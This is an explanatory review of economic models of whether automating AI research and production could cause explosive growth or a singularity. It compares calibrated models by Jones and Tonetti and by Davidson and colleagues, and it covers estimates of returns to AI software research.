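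Nordhaus tested this on 89 categories of US consumer spending from 1929 to 2012. Categories whose relative prices fell fastest tended to lose share of spending, as happens when goods are poor substitutes. The test is fair only if prices fell because of better technology and not because of changes in demand, which he assumed.

A singularity proper would have to come from production, with machines replacing labour easily enough to sustain growth by themselves. The following table gives the main signs and the findings, as Trammell and Korinek summarise the version of the study that Nordhaus published in 2021:

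| Expected sign | Finding |
|---|---|
| Consumers shift spending towards goods that are getting cheaper | Failed |
| Capital easily replaces labour (elasticity above 1) | Failed |
| Economic growth speeds up | Failed |
| Capital's share of income rises | Modest rises at most, with other likely causes |
| Information technology takes a rapidly rising share of capital | No rapid rise |

Capital's share of income came closest to passing, but it can rise for reasons unrelated to automation, such as weaker competition between firms.

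Unpublished work by either Trammell or Korinek extends the tests to 2025 and provides the newest figures. According to their review, the conclusions are the same, and the industries that supply robots and computer equipment show little sign of machines driving an explosion in machine production. The review also cites a 2025 study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, which found only modest productivity gains from language models up to then.

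These results are good evidence that a gradual, economy-wide approach to a singularity was not under way by 2025. They are less reassuring about sudden changes. In the model with expensive robots, none of the signs appears until robots become worth building. Trammell and Korinek point out that national statistics might also show little beforehand if the loop began inside AI research. But an explanation that predicts no early signs is hard to test, so their absence should not count in its favour.

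### How much depends on the equations

A sceptic could object that all these singularities come from the choice of equations. The objection is strongest against partial automation. The two-equation model uses powers of K and A, a form that economists call Cobb–Douglas, in which the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1. If the elasticity is slightly lower, the result for half-automated production and research no longer holds.

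Suppose machines and people start out equally important to production and technology stays fixed. The most that output could ever rise through adding machines alone is

| Elasticity of substitution | Greatest possible rise in output |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0.8 | 16-fold |
| 0.9 | 512-fold |
| 1 | no limit |

Nobody can measure the elasticity of substitution precisely enough to distinguish 0.99 from 1. Most estimates for capital and labour are well below 1, which is strong evidence against a singularity while people still do many of the tasks. This evidence matters little if machines can do everything, because no task then depends on scarce human labour. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether automation will ever be complete, or close enough to complete that the remaining tasks don't matter.

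Trammell and Korinek note that the elasticity may also vary with how scarce labour is, and may drift over time for other reasons. AI that could do more kinds of work would presumably raise it, so past estimates are a poor guide to its future value. The other exponents may fall. If there are a finite number of technologies to discover, φ must eventually fall without limit, and progress stops no matter how many machines do research.

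The historical record can't settle which equation for research is right. Jones's 1995 explanation of steady growth is that ideas get harder to find while the number of researchers grows. Alternatively, extra researchers may add hardly anything, perhaps because experiments must be done in sequence. Bloom and colleagues estimated the ratio of λ to β, but Trammell and Korinek explain that one can't tell from this ratio whether both numbers are high or both are close to zero. A huge supply of machine researchers would speed up progress if Jones is right, but the pace would soon reach a ceiling if extra researchers add hardly anything.

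Other equations make a singularity easier to reach. In a model by Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alex Oettl, researchers find new ideas by combining old ones, and the number of possible combinations doubles with each new idea. In Trammell and Korinek's version, researchers now benefit only from the logarithm of that number. If AI helped them benefit from even a small power of it, the model would produce a singularity.

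Economists' preferences have also affected which models they study. Aghion and colleagues concentrate on elasticities below 1, partly because at higher values capital accumulation can produce explosive growth without any researchers. Trammell and Korinek object that economists have neglected explosive cases because they habitually study only models with roughly constant growth, not because plausible models rule them out. Economists chose the stable models to match two centuries of steady growth, so the models' stability is not additional evidence that growth will stay steady.

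## Bottlenecks: two calibrated models that disagree

Two papers try to measure how far the real economy is from a singularity. Each calibrates a model, choosing numbers that make its equations reproduce known data, and each model includes the loop in which automation leads to ideas and ideas lead to more automation. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) finds that US growth will rise slowly from 2 percent a year to about 2.5 percent by 2075 if AI continues the automation of the past. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy that reaches a singularity within six years.

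### Weak links and unlimited software

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read scans better. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that there are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of the job. When a machine does that part cheaply, the parts that still need a person become the weak links, and people who can do them become more valuable.

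Jones and Tonetti treat the whole economy this way, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, below 1. At σ = ½, output behaves like the average speed of a journey. If one leg takes up 2 percent of the travel time and that time falls to zero, the journey takes 98 percent as long and the average speed rises by about 2 percent. Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP, so unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2 percent.

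The general formula for the gain is

new GDP / old GDP = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where s is the share of GDP that the tasks earn today. Jones and Tonetti also apply it to all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer, which they take to be a third of GDP. The result depends heavily on σ:

| σ | GDP with unlimited software (today = 1) | GDP with unlimited cognitive work (today = 1) |
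|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.50 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 38 |

The well-known 2 percent gain from unlimited software therefore assumes σ = ½. At σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain is less than 1 percent. An earlier version of their paper, quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *The Slow Singularity*, used ½ for the cognitive example too and got a gain of 50 percent.

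The formula understates the gain in one respect, because it leaves displaced cognitive workers idle. If they moved into the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be 48 percent instead of 19.

The software example is also narrower than it seems. The 2 percent is what software earns for the tasks it does now. If better software could drive lorries, lorry driving would become an unlimited task too, and s would be larger. The calculation also holds everything else fixed, including research, so it doesn't cover software that helps invent better chips or software.

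The evidence for a low σ is reasonably good. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently. The same pattern in Nordhaus's consumer data was a sign of poor substitutes. Jones and Tonetti also cite estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, which range from 0.3 to 0.7. They treat these as upper limits on σ because the estimates include the effect of firms switching whole tasks to machines. The evidence supports a σ below 1 much more firmly than it supports a σ of 0.3.

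### What automation did for past growth

To calibrate the model, Jones and Tonetti first ask how much automation contributed in the past. A firm automates a task when a machine can do it as cheaply as a person. The firm saves nothing at first because the costs are equal, and the gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than the person would have.

They turn this into a formula for total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital don't explain:

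productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' edge

The baseline is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus any general improvements. The edge is how much faster machines improve than people. For US private business from 1950 to 2023, productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year and capital's share averaged 0.35. Jones and Tonetti estimate the baseline at no more than −0.1 percent and the edge at 3.6 percentage points or more. On these numbers, people hardly improved at all. (A graduate today, they suggest, is probably not much better at inverting a matrix without a computer than a graduate in 1950.)

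The estimate depends on how fast machines took over tasks, which no statistical office records. Jones and Tonetti asked Deep Research, OpenAI's AI research tool, to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how automated each one was at different dates. They call the measurement "heroic". By this measure, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Over the whole period, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

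If the true rate was half that, the minimum edge falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the conclusion about the past largely disappears. Jones and Tonetti also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. They defend this with Moravec's observation that tasks which are hard for people are often easy for machines.

How much automation contributed to past growth depends on how the question is framed. Switching tasks from people to machines contributed nothing in itself. But if firms had used machines only for the tasks machines did in 1950, at least 87 percent of productivity growth would have been lost, even with those machines still improving, because the tasks left to people would have limited overall growth. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, puts the figure at around half.

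The 29 March version of the paper carries a warning that its numbers may change, and some already have. The February abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), gave machines an edge of at least 5 points a year, compared with at least 3 points across all sectors in the March version.

### Two simulated futures

In the forward-looking part of the model, output funds research, research produces ideas, and ideas improve machines. Machines become cheap enough to take over more tasks, which raises output again. Research uses the same mix of people and machines as other production, so automating one automates the other. Ideas get harder to find at the rate Bloom and colleagues estimated, which makes the returns ratio r about ⅓. People get 0.5 percent better at their tasks each year, a figure Jones and Tonetti chose by "introspection".

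They run the model with two speeds of machine improvement. In one scenario, machines keep the 3.6-point edge they had in US business. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, where the edge was 9.5 points.

The newest results are in the slides for Jones's 1 May talk. If AI continues past trends, growth rises from 2.0 percent in 2020 to 2.3 percent in 2040, 2.6 percent in 2060 and 3.0 percent in 2080. Income per person in 2060 is then 15 percent higher than it would be with growth fixed at 2 percent. The same comparison gave 19 percent in Jones's February slides and 13 percent in the March paper, but growth rises slowly in all three versions.

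In the computer-industry scenario, which Jones labels "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth is 4.7 percent at the start, 7.3 percent in 2030 and 13 percent in 2040, when income per person is 3.2 times what it would have been on its old trend. In the March version, growth rates were somewhat lower, and income became infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always needed people.

The difference between the scenarios depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ. A 1 percent rise in total output pays for more research, which leads to more automation, which eventually raises income per person by Φ percent. When Φ is above 1, each round of growth sets off a larger one, and the economy has a singularity. Φ is 2.06 in the computer-industry scenario and 0.95 in the other.

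A value of 0.95 is very close to the threshold. With the population growing by 1 percent a year, it implies that economic growth settles at 19 percent a year, but only after a very long time. At 0.90 the final rate would be 9 percent, and at 0.98 it would be 49 percent. Nobody can estimate Φ that precisely, so the model is a poor guide to the very long run. Its forecast of small changes over the next few decades is more reliable, because a feedback loop this close to the threshold changes the growth rate only slowly.

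Weak links also delay the singularity in the fast scenario. If we treat Φ as the growth exponent in the simple growth equation and start with growth of 4.2 percent, as in the March version, the singularity comes after 23 years. In the full model it takes about 40 years, because the tasks that people still do limit output until machines take them over.

Much also depends on whether machines can take over the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti model three possibilities for each scenario. If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes even when AI only continues past trends. If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. In the third case, the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and the outcome depends on Φ. If machines improve at their usual pace, the three paths look the same for the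 next 75 years, so data from those years couldn't show which path the economy is on.

Even if 3 percent of tasks could never be automated, output could still grow greatly. By the model's equations, raising the automated share from 81 percent of tasks to 97 percent, with unlimited machines for all of them, would multiply output per worker by about 18. Output per worker in the United States rose by roughly that much over the past 150 years.

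Harm could come quickly even if the gains come slowly. Jones warns that when every link is essential, breaking one can be very damaging, and a system that is superhuman at software could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before it made people much richer.

### A network of research fields

Jones and Tonetti's model has one stock of ideas for the whole economy. Davidson and colleagues divide research into sectors, and progress in each sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better AI software helps engineers design chips, and better chips let researchers run more software experiments.

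Like the two industries that supplied each other with tools, linked sectors can run away together even if each would slow down by itself. Suppose that each percent of progress in software leads to a further 0.7 percent in software and 0.4 percent in chips. Each percent of progress in chips leads to 0.6 percent in chips and 0.5 percent in software. With the links cut, progress in either field fades, since 0.7 and 0.6 are both below 1. With the links in place, each percent of progress anywhere leads to 1.1 percent more in total, and each round is larger than the last. (The numbers are only an illustration. The test for two linked fields has the same form as the one for capital and ideas: the product of the cross-links, 0.4 × 0.5, must exceed (1 − 0.7) × (1 − 0.6).)

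Davidson and colleagues call the links between research fields a technological loop. They add an economic loop, in which better technology raises output and the extra output pays for more research. In their model, growth becomes explosive, meaning that its rate keeps rising, when the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* expresses this condition in dollars, requiring that a dollar spent on running AI ultimately return more than a dollar of output.

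Automation strengthens both loops, because extra income can buy computers much faster than it can train chip designers.

In the simulation with the six-year result, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Davidson and colleagues call the simulation simple and calibrate it to recent trends in AI progress. The six-year result depends on full automation of software research, which they assume rather than forecast. They also report that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if task automation advances fast enough.

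Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, a non-mathematical companion to work by two of the four economists, Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, roughly estimates the chance that each of three loops could sustain accelerating progress. The estimates are about 50 percent for better software alone, 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for producing more chips. These are judgements, but they show why the links matter, since a research programme that can succeed through any one of several loops, or a combination of them, has better odds than one that depends on software alone.

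### Where the forecasts diverge

The models disagree partly because software plays a different role in each. In Jones and Tonetti's model, better software speeds up research only by making the whole economy richer, and software is a small part of the economy. In the network model, software research feeds directly into itself and into other research. Unlimited software can therefore be worth 2 percent of GDP in the first model and help start a singularity in the second without a mathematical contradiction.

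The initial growth rate matters at least as much as the strength of the feedback. A blow-up in six years requires (p − 1) times the initial growth rate to equal one-sixth. With a growth exponent p of 2.06, as in the computer-industry scenario, the initial rate must be 16 percent a year. That is impossibly fast for a rich country's economy but modest by the standards of recent AI software. The same strength of feedback could therefore produce a blow-up in 6 years or 23, depending on whether the calculation starts from the growth of AI or of GDP. Which starting point is appropriate depends on whether rapid progress in AI quickly leads to rapid progress in everything else.

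σ has a different effect. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula,

Φ ≈ (0.5 + x / (1 − σ)) / 3

where x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5 is the yearly improvement in people and 3 is the growth of total output in percent. It gives these values:

| σ | Φ at the business rate (x = 1.7) | Φ at the computer-industry rate (x = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
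| 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 4.6 |

These estimates are rough, because a full recalibration would change the other inputs too. At σ = ½, which is within the range of published estimates for capital and labour, even the ordinary pace of automation puts Φ above 1. But the singularity would still be 167 years away, by the simple formula with growth starting at 2 percent. A higher σ can create a singularity in the slow scenario, but only very fast automation or a much higher initial growth rate would bring one within a decade.

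The 19 percent of tasks that people still did in 2023 can illustrate what "fast enough" might involve. If machines automated 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year, the historical rate, people's share of all tasks would fall to 1 percent after about 170 years. At 4 percent a year, that would take a little over 70 years. For it to happen in six years, machines would have to automate about 39 percent of the remaining tasks each year, more than twenty times the historical rate.

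Davidson and colleagues' 5 percent isn't comparable to the 81 percent in Jones and Tonetti's data. The 81 percent includes everything machines have taken over, from threshing grain to adding up accounts, while the 5 percent is a scenario for sectors outside software. Both papers start at a point where most human jobs still exist. They differ on how much an automated software sector can achieve before machines take over the rest.

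### Objections to the slow forecast

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts Jones and Tonetti's account of the past but doubts that it settles much about AI. One complaint is that their model can't represent AI improving itself, because it doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas. This is a serious gap, which the network model fills.

Coey also notes that in the model, ideas improve machines across the board, whereas companies have strong incentives to work on the bottlenecks. That is true, but companies had the same incentives in the past, and the measured rate of 1.7 percent already reflects their efforts. The objection holds only if AI makes bottlenecks easier to address than they used to be.

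A stronger objection is that AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would reduce the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If AI raised the exponent φ in the research equation from −2 to −1 and changed nothing else, r would rise from ⅓ to ½ and Φ from 0.95 to about 1.4, so the slow scenario would eventually end in a singularity. Estimates based on human research can't rule this out, but as Coey says, the evidence for it so far is anecdotal.

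His suggestion to add digital workers changes less than it seems to. Machines and people are already perfect substitutes within each task in the model, so a digital worker is just a very versatile machine, and it removes a bottleneck only if it can do the bottleneck task. A related and more damaging point is that AI might make people better at the tasks they keep, instead of replacing them. If people improved by 2 percent a year instead of 0.5 percent, growth in the ending with permanent human tasks would settle at 2 percent.

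A July post on the blog Bayesian Investor focuses on the pace of automation. The blogger attributes a σ of 0.2 to Jones and Tonetti, lower than in their March version, but argues that the value stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links. Jones and Tonetti name caring for a confused patient at night and rewiring an old building as tasks likely to need people for decades. The blogger expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at any of those tasks that growth requires, and expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Energy and other physical inputs would then become the main limits.

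This argument focuses on the right number, but its evidence is thin. It relies partly on the trend in how long a task AI can complete, as measured by METR, a research organisation, and the blogger simply claims that this trend extends to physical work. One fair objection is that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the recent advances. Their 1.7 percent is therefore out of date as a measure of the present, but the objection doesn't provide a better figure.

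In his May talk, Jones gives a partial answer by noting that self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after the 2005 race held by the US defence agency DARPA. The example shows how long the last few percent of a task can take even when the early results are impressive, though it can't prove that the next technology will be slow. He and Tonetti also describe their two scenarios as extremes and expect reality to be a mix of them.

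### What would tell the models apart

GDP offers an early test of the computer-industry scenario, which begins in 2020 with growth of more than 4 percent a year. The United States did not sustain that rate in the years that followed. Defenders of the scenario could say that it starts only when AI brings computer-like progress to the whole economy, which would delay its dates by however long that takes. GDP is a much less useful test of the network model, whose loop starts inside AI research.

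The yearly rate at which machines take over remaining human tasks would be more informative. If it stays near 2 percent outside software while coding becomes almost free, Jones and Tonetti are probably right about weak links. A rise to 10 or 20 percent across many industries would be evidence for a fast transition, whatever the exact value of σ. Measuring the rate would require a better method than asking a language model about tasks in 1957.

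A lasting rise in the income share of computers and AI would also be evidence against weak links. A rise of only a few years wouldn't be enough, because the share also rose during the dot-com boom and then fell.

The network model's sharpest prediction is that growth will accelerate quickly after AI takes over software research. On a power-law path to a singularity in six years, the growth rate doubles within three years and doubles again eighteen months later. Chip design and other linked fields should speed up too. If software research were fully automated and its progress had not accelerated after three years, the six-year simulation would be wrong, though a slower singularity would still be possible.

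## The loop from AI to AI research: measuring its strength

The six-year simulation assumes that AI has already taken over all software research. What happens next depends partly on a loop that needs no new chips, factories or customers. AI systems improve AI software, the better software lets the same computers do more research, and that research improves the software again. Software here means everything except the machines, including algorithms, code and training data. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, focus on this loop because a company can use better software almost at once, while better hardware takes years to manufacture and install.

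The automated workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues start from OpenAI's computers, which can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). On a test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. This estimate assumes that an AI as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than today's models. By comparison, leading AI companies employ a few thousand human researchers.

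### The growth exponent of automated research

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, a company needs half as much computing for the same result. Recent models of AI research borrow the equation that Jones wrote in 1995 for ideas in the whole economy:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that converts labour into progress. As before, λ is the response of research to effort and β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If λ is ½, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, because they duplicate one another's work. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A halves the growth rate.

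While people do the research, L can grow only as fast as companies hire. Once AI does all of it, labour equals the computing power available for research, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so L = CA. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C is fixed, δC^λ is a constant, and what remains is the familiar growth equation with

p = 1 + λ − β

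Each doubling of A doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. Each doubling also uses up the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth therefore speeds up when the returns ratio r = λ/β is above 1.

The substitution L = CA is exact if A measures how efficiently AI runs. Most available data instead measure how efficiently a company can train a model to a given standard. More efficient training gives the company a better model, not more copies of the old one. The equation still works if the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, but nobody knows whether it does. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) points out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would do little for research. By the same reasoning, a somewhat more intelligent model might do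 far more for research than a somewhat larger number of models.

### How researchers estimate λ and β

In their study for Epoch AI, a research institute, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill looked at computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They measured effort by the number of papers published in each field every year, and results by earlier estimates of how fast software had become more efficient. In language models, for example, a given level of performance might need about a third as much training compute each year as the year before.

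Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90 percent intervals are wide, running from 1.1 to 3.2 for language models and from 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7 for the other two fields. Chan and colleagues average the exponents across the three fields and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.4 and p = 1.39.

A λ of 1.40 is strange. It implies that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas the theory behind the equation normally takes λ to be at most 1. Ho and Whitfill themselves call such values unrealistic. The cause is a shortage of data. They had only one average rate of software progress for each field, not a record of how the rate varied from year to year. When efficiency and effort both grow steadily, the equation reduces to

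growth rate of A = r × growth rate of effort

Such data determine only the ratio of λ to β. Exponents of 1.40 and 1.01 fit exactly as well as 0.70 and 0.505, so the separate values depend heavily on the statistical method's starting assumptions. Ho and Whitfill hope the ratio is more trustworthy than either exponent.

Even the ratio changes with the measure of effort. Paper counts miss ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a technique used in language models that owes much to work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on staff and computing at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew at a continuous rate of 0.85 a year and spending on computing at 1.3. With computing given two-thirds of the weight, effort grew at 1.15 a year. Software efficiency grew at about 1.1, so r is 0.96, just below the threshold.

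That measure is incomplete too, because it leaves out university research, which also benefits OpenAI. Universities have probably added people and computers more slowly than companies have, so including them would lower the measured growth of effort and raise r.

Chan and colleagues describe further errors in both directions. Companies were buying much more computing power throughout the period, and some of the apparent progress in software may have come from that, which would make r look too high. But the estimates mostly cover the initial training of models and leave out later improvements, such as further training and better tools, which would make r look too low. Nobody has a good way yet to add these errors up. The data slightly favour an r above 1, but that doesn't account for the computing power that experiments need.

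### From exponents to dates

Whether the model has a singularity depends on the ratio of λ to β, but the date depends on their difference. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software efficiency currently doubles every 4.5 months, which is a continuous growth rate of 15.4 percent a month. If AI takes over all the research today and progress starts at that pace, the formula for the blow-up date gives

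T = 1 / (0.39 × 0.154) = 16.6 months

The same calculation with other exponents shows how little the data settle:

| λ | β | r | Blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 23 months |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.39 | 46 months |
| 0.91 | 1.01 | 0.90 | never |

All of the first three rows fit Ho and Whitfill's averages equally well, yet the dates differ by more than two years.

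Chan and colleagues also arrive at about 17 months, but for a tenfold rise in the pace of progress, when a year's progress at today's pace would take five weeks. They assume that the first doubling takes the full 4.5 months and each later one takes 76 percent as long as the one before, so the tenfold rise comes after about eight and a half doublings. If the doublings continued for ever, they would take 19 months in total, so on this way of counting the singularity would come two months after the tenfold rise.

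In the last row, growth slows gently. With computing power fixed, the growth rate takes more than five years to halve, and by then software is about a thousand times as efficient as at the start. After six months, software would be 3.1 times as efficient in the first row and 2.4 times in the last. A company that carefully tracked its own efficiency and held everything else steady could probably tell the two cases apart within a year of full automation.

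The fast version would run into limits before the singularity. By the ninth doubling, the company would need another doubling every 16 days. Training a leading model can take three months or more, so the company would have to keep improving an existing model instead of starting afresh each time. Ord's result on generation time shows that any fixed minimum time for a round of improvement rules out a singularity. A ceiling on efficiency would come later. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that efficiency could rise by a factor of between a million and ten million billion after automation. In the first row of the table, a million-fold gain comes only two days before the singularity.

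### A diagram of elasticities

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model the loop without assuming fixed exponents. They draw it as a diagram with an arrow from each input to whatever it helps produce. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage rise in the output when that input rises by 1 percent.

The basic diagram has two loops. One runs directly from existing software to new improvements, which may become easier or harder to find. The other, which Cunningham and colleagues call the core feedback loop, runs from better software to more capable AI and back to new improvements. A loop's strength is the product of the elasticities along it, and the total feedback is the sum of the loops' strengths.

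With the averaged exponents from Chan and colleagues, the direct loop contributes 1 − β, or −0.01, and the core loop contributes λ, or 1.40. The sum is 1.39, which equals p. So when the elasticities are constant, the diagram is another way to write the growth equation.

When the sum is above 1, software improves at a rising percentage rate even if the number of people and the amount of computing stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues call this "self-sustaining acceleration". It is a weaker condition than a singularity, because the elasticities can change as software improves. In Ord's example of growth at the speed A log(A), the sum stays above 1 but falls towards 1 as A grows, and A never reaches infinity in finite time.

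The sum can also drop below 1 and end the acceleration. The paper calls such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. If training a model involves two equally expensive steps and AI is good at improving only one of them, then even making that step free would only halve the total cost. A method close to its natural limit also has little room to improve. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Both problems are smaller versions of the weak links in the earlier economic models.

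AI might also get rapidly better at AI research without getting much better at anything else. It can get quick feedback on its mistakes when it writes software that a computer can test automatically, but many other kinds of work do not provide such quick feedback. The core loop would still run, because it needs only the skills that help to improve software, but the economy would benefit far less.

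### Is the present loop strong enough?

To compare the loop with the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They ask how much each extra point must help researchers for the loop to sustain itself.

Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1, and 15 percent more effort eventually gives 15 percent more efficiency. If better software acts like extra computing, that is equivalent to 15 percent more training compute. In past data, multiplying compute by 2.72 has gone with a rise of 6.5 points, so 15 percent more compute corresponds to about one point. A one-point gain that raises research productivity by 15 percent would therefore be enough to produce the next point.

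The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company released in February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain.

The 9 percent is probably too high for the period as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gain, and people's labour is only one of the inputs to research. The survey also concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a different model from the one whose score they used. But the figure is an average over the whole period, so it would not show a rise within it. AI coding tools were of doubtful value at the start, and OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing that goes to AI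 coding grew 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but appears to be strengthening.

That conclusion depends on an uncertain estimate of past progress. The paper lists several published figures for the yearly gain in software efficiency. If effort still triples each year and nothing else changes, they imply these thresholds:

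| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Research gain needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold (the paper's choice) | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

With the last figure, a 9 percent gain would be enough. The 10-fold estimate covers every stage of making a model, while the 3-fold estimate covers only the initial training, so the higher one is not obviously wrong. Writing for METR, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. The calculation is more useful for identifying what to measure than for settling the question. AI companies could narrow the range considerably by publishing how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour.

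These results are also not independent. Whitfill helped write both this paper and the study that produced the values Chan and colleagues use. Agreement among a few people who share data shouldn't count as several separate confirmations.

### Fast progress without self-amplification

It is tempting to judge the loop by how fast AI is improving. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, explains why this can mislead. His measure resembles the reproduction number of a disease, which is the average number of people that each patient infects. For AI research it is

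R = χa / σ

The recursive gain, a, measures how much a small improvement in AI could raise later research productivity. The fraction χ is the part of that gain that survives testing, review and training to reach the next system. The hardening rate, σ, measures how much harder further progress becomes. A small extra improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle when R is above 1, and its effect fades when R is below 1.

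If the exponents are constant and none of the potential gain is lost, a equals λ, σ equals β, and R equals the returns ratio r. The fraction χ accounts for losses, which the simpler equation leaves out. Suppose r is 1.39 but only 60 percent of the potential gain gets through, because people can't check the AI's work fast enough. R is then 0.83, and the loop doesn't amplify. A company could raise R above 1 by speeding up its reviews, without making its AI more capable.

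Burtsev's R measures the balance between feedback and difficulty, not the overall speed of research. If a company doubles its staff and computers, it finds improvements twice as fast but also uses up the easier ideas twice as fast, so R doesn't change. AI can therefore improve very quickly because companies keep spending more, even while R stays well below 1.

Conversely, an observer could easily miss a loop just above the threshold when progress is already rapid. Amplification there is slow, and the time a gain takes to reach the next system limits it further. With R at 1.2 and a delay of half a year, the effect of a small extra improvement would take at least 1.9 years to double, however much a company spent.

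Feedback below the threshold still speeds up AI progress. In one of Burtsev's simulations without feedback, AI takes 96 years to get 80 percent of the way to a ceiling. With weak feedback, where R never reaches 0.2, it takes 74 years. These numbers illustrate the model and are not forecasts, since nobody has measured a or χ.

Improvements also spread between companies through published papers, shared code and people who change jobs. Companies that exchange improvements, like linked research fields, can amplify them together even if R is below 1 inside each company, as Burtsev shows. Measurements from a single laboratory could therefore understate the loop's strength.

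### Experiments need computers as well as researchers

The main objection to an explosion in software alone is that researchers need computers to test their ideas. Twenty million automated researchers would spend much of their time waiting for results if they had no more computing power for experiments than a few thousand people had. The equation L = CA leaves this out, because it includes the computers that run the researchers but not those that run the experiments.

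Ho and Whitfill make a rough correction. OpenAI's budget for 2024 had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computing, which gives computing 59 percent of the total. A fuller account of research costs gives about 75 percent. They take two-thirds as a middle value. If companies spend their money sensibly, this is also roughly the weight of computing in producing research, so that

effort = L^(1/3) × K^(2/3)

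where K is the computing power for experiments. With K fixed, doubling the researchers raises effort by only 26 percent, and the effective returns ratio is a third of the original one. The central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.63. Even the top of the interval for language models, 3.2, becomes only 1.07.

This formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between researchers and computers. If the elasticity is lower, a fixed supply of computers eventually stops the acceleration, whatever the value of r. If it is higher, researchers can largely make up for a shortage of computers, and the original r is a better guide.

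Whitfill and the economist Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity in 2025, and the result depended on what counts as a useful experiment. Researchers and computers can replace each other fairly easily if small experiments are good enough, but very poorly if experiments must be close to the size of the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

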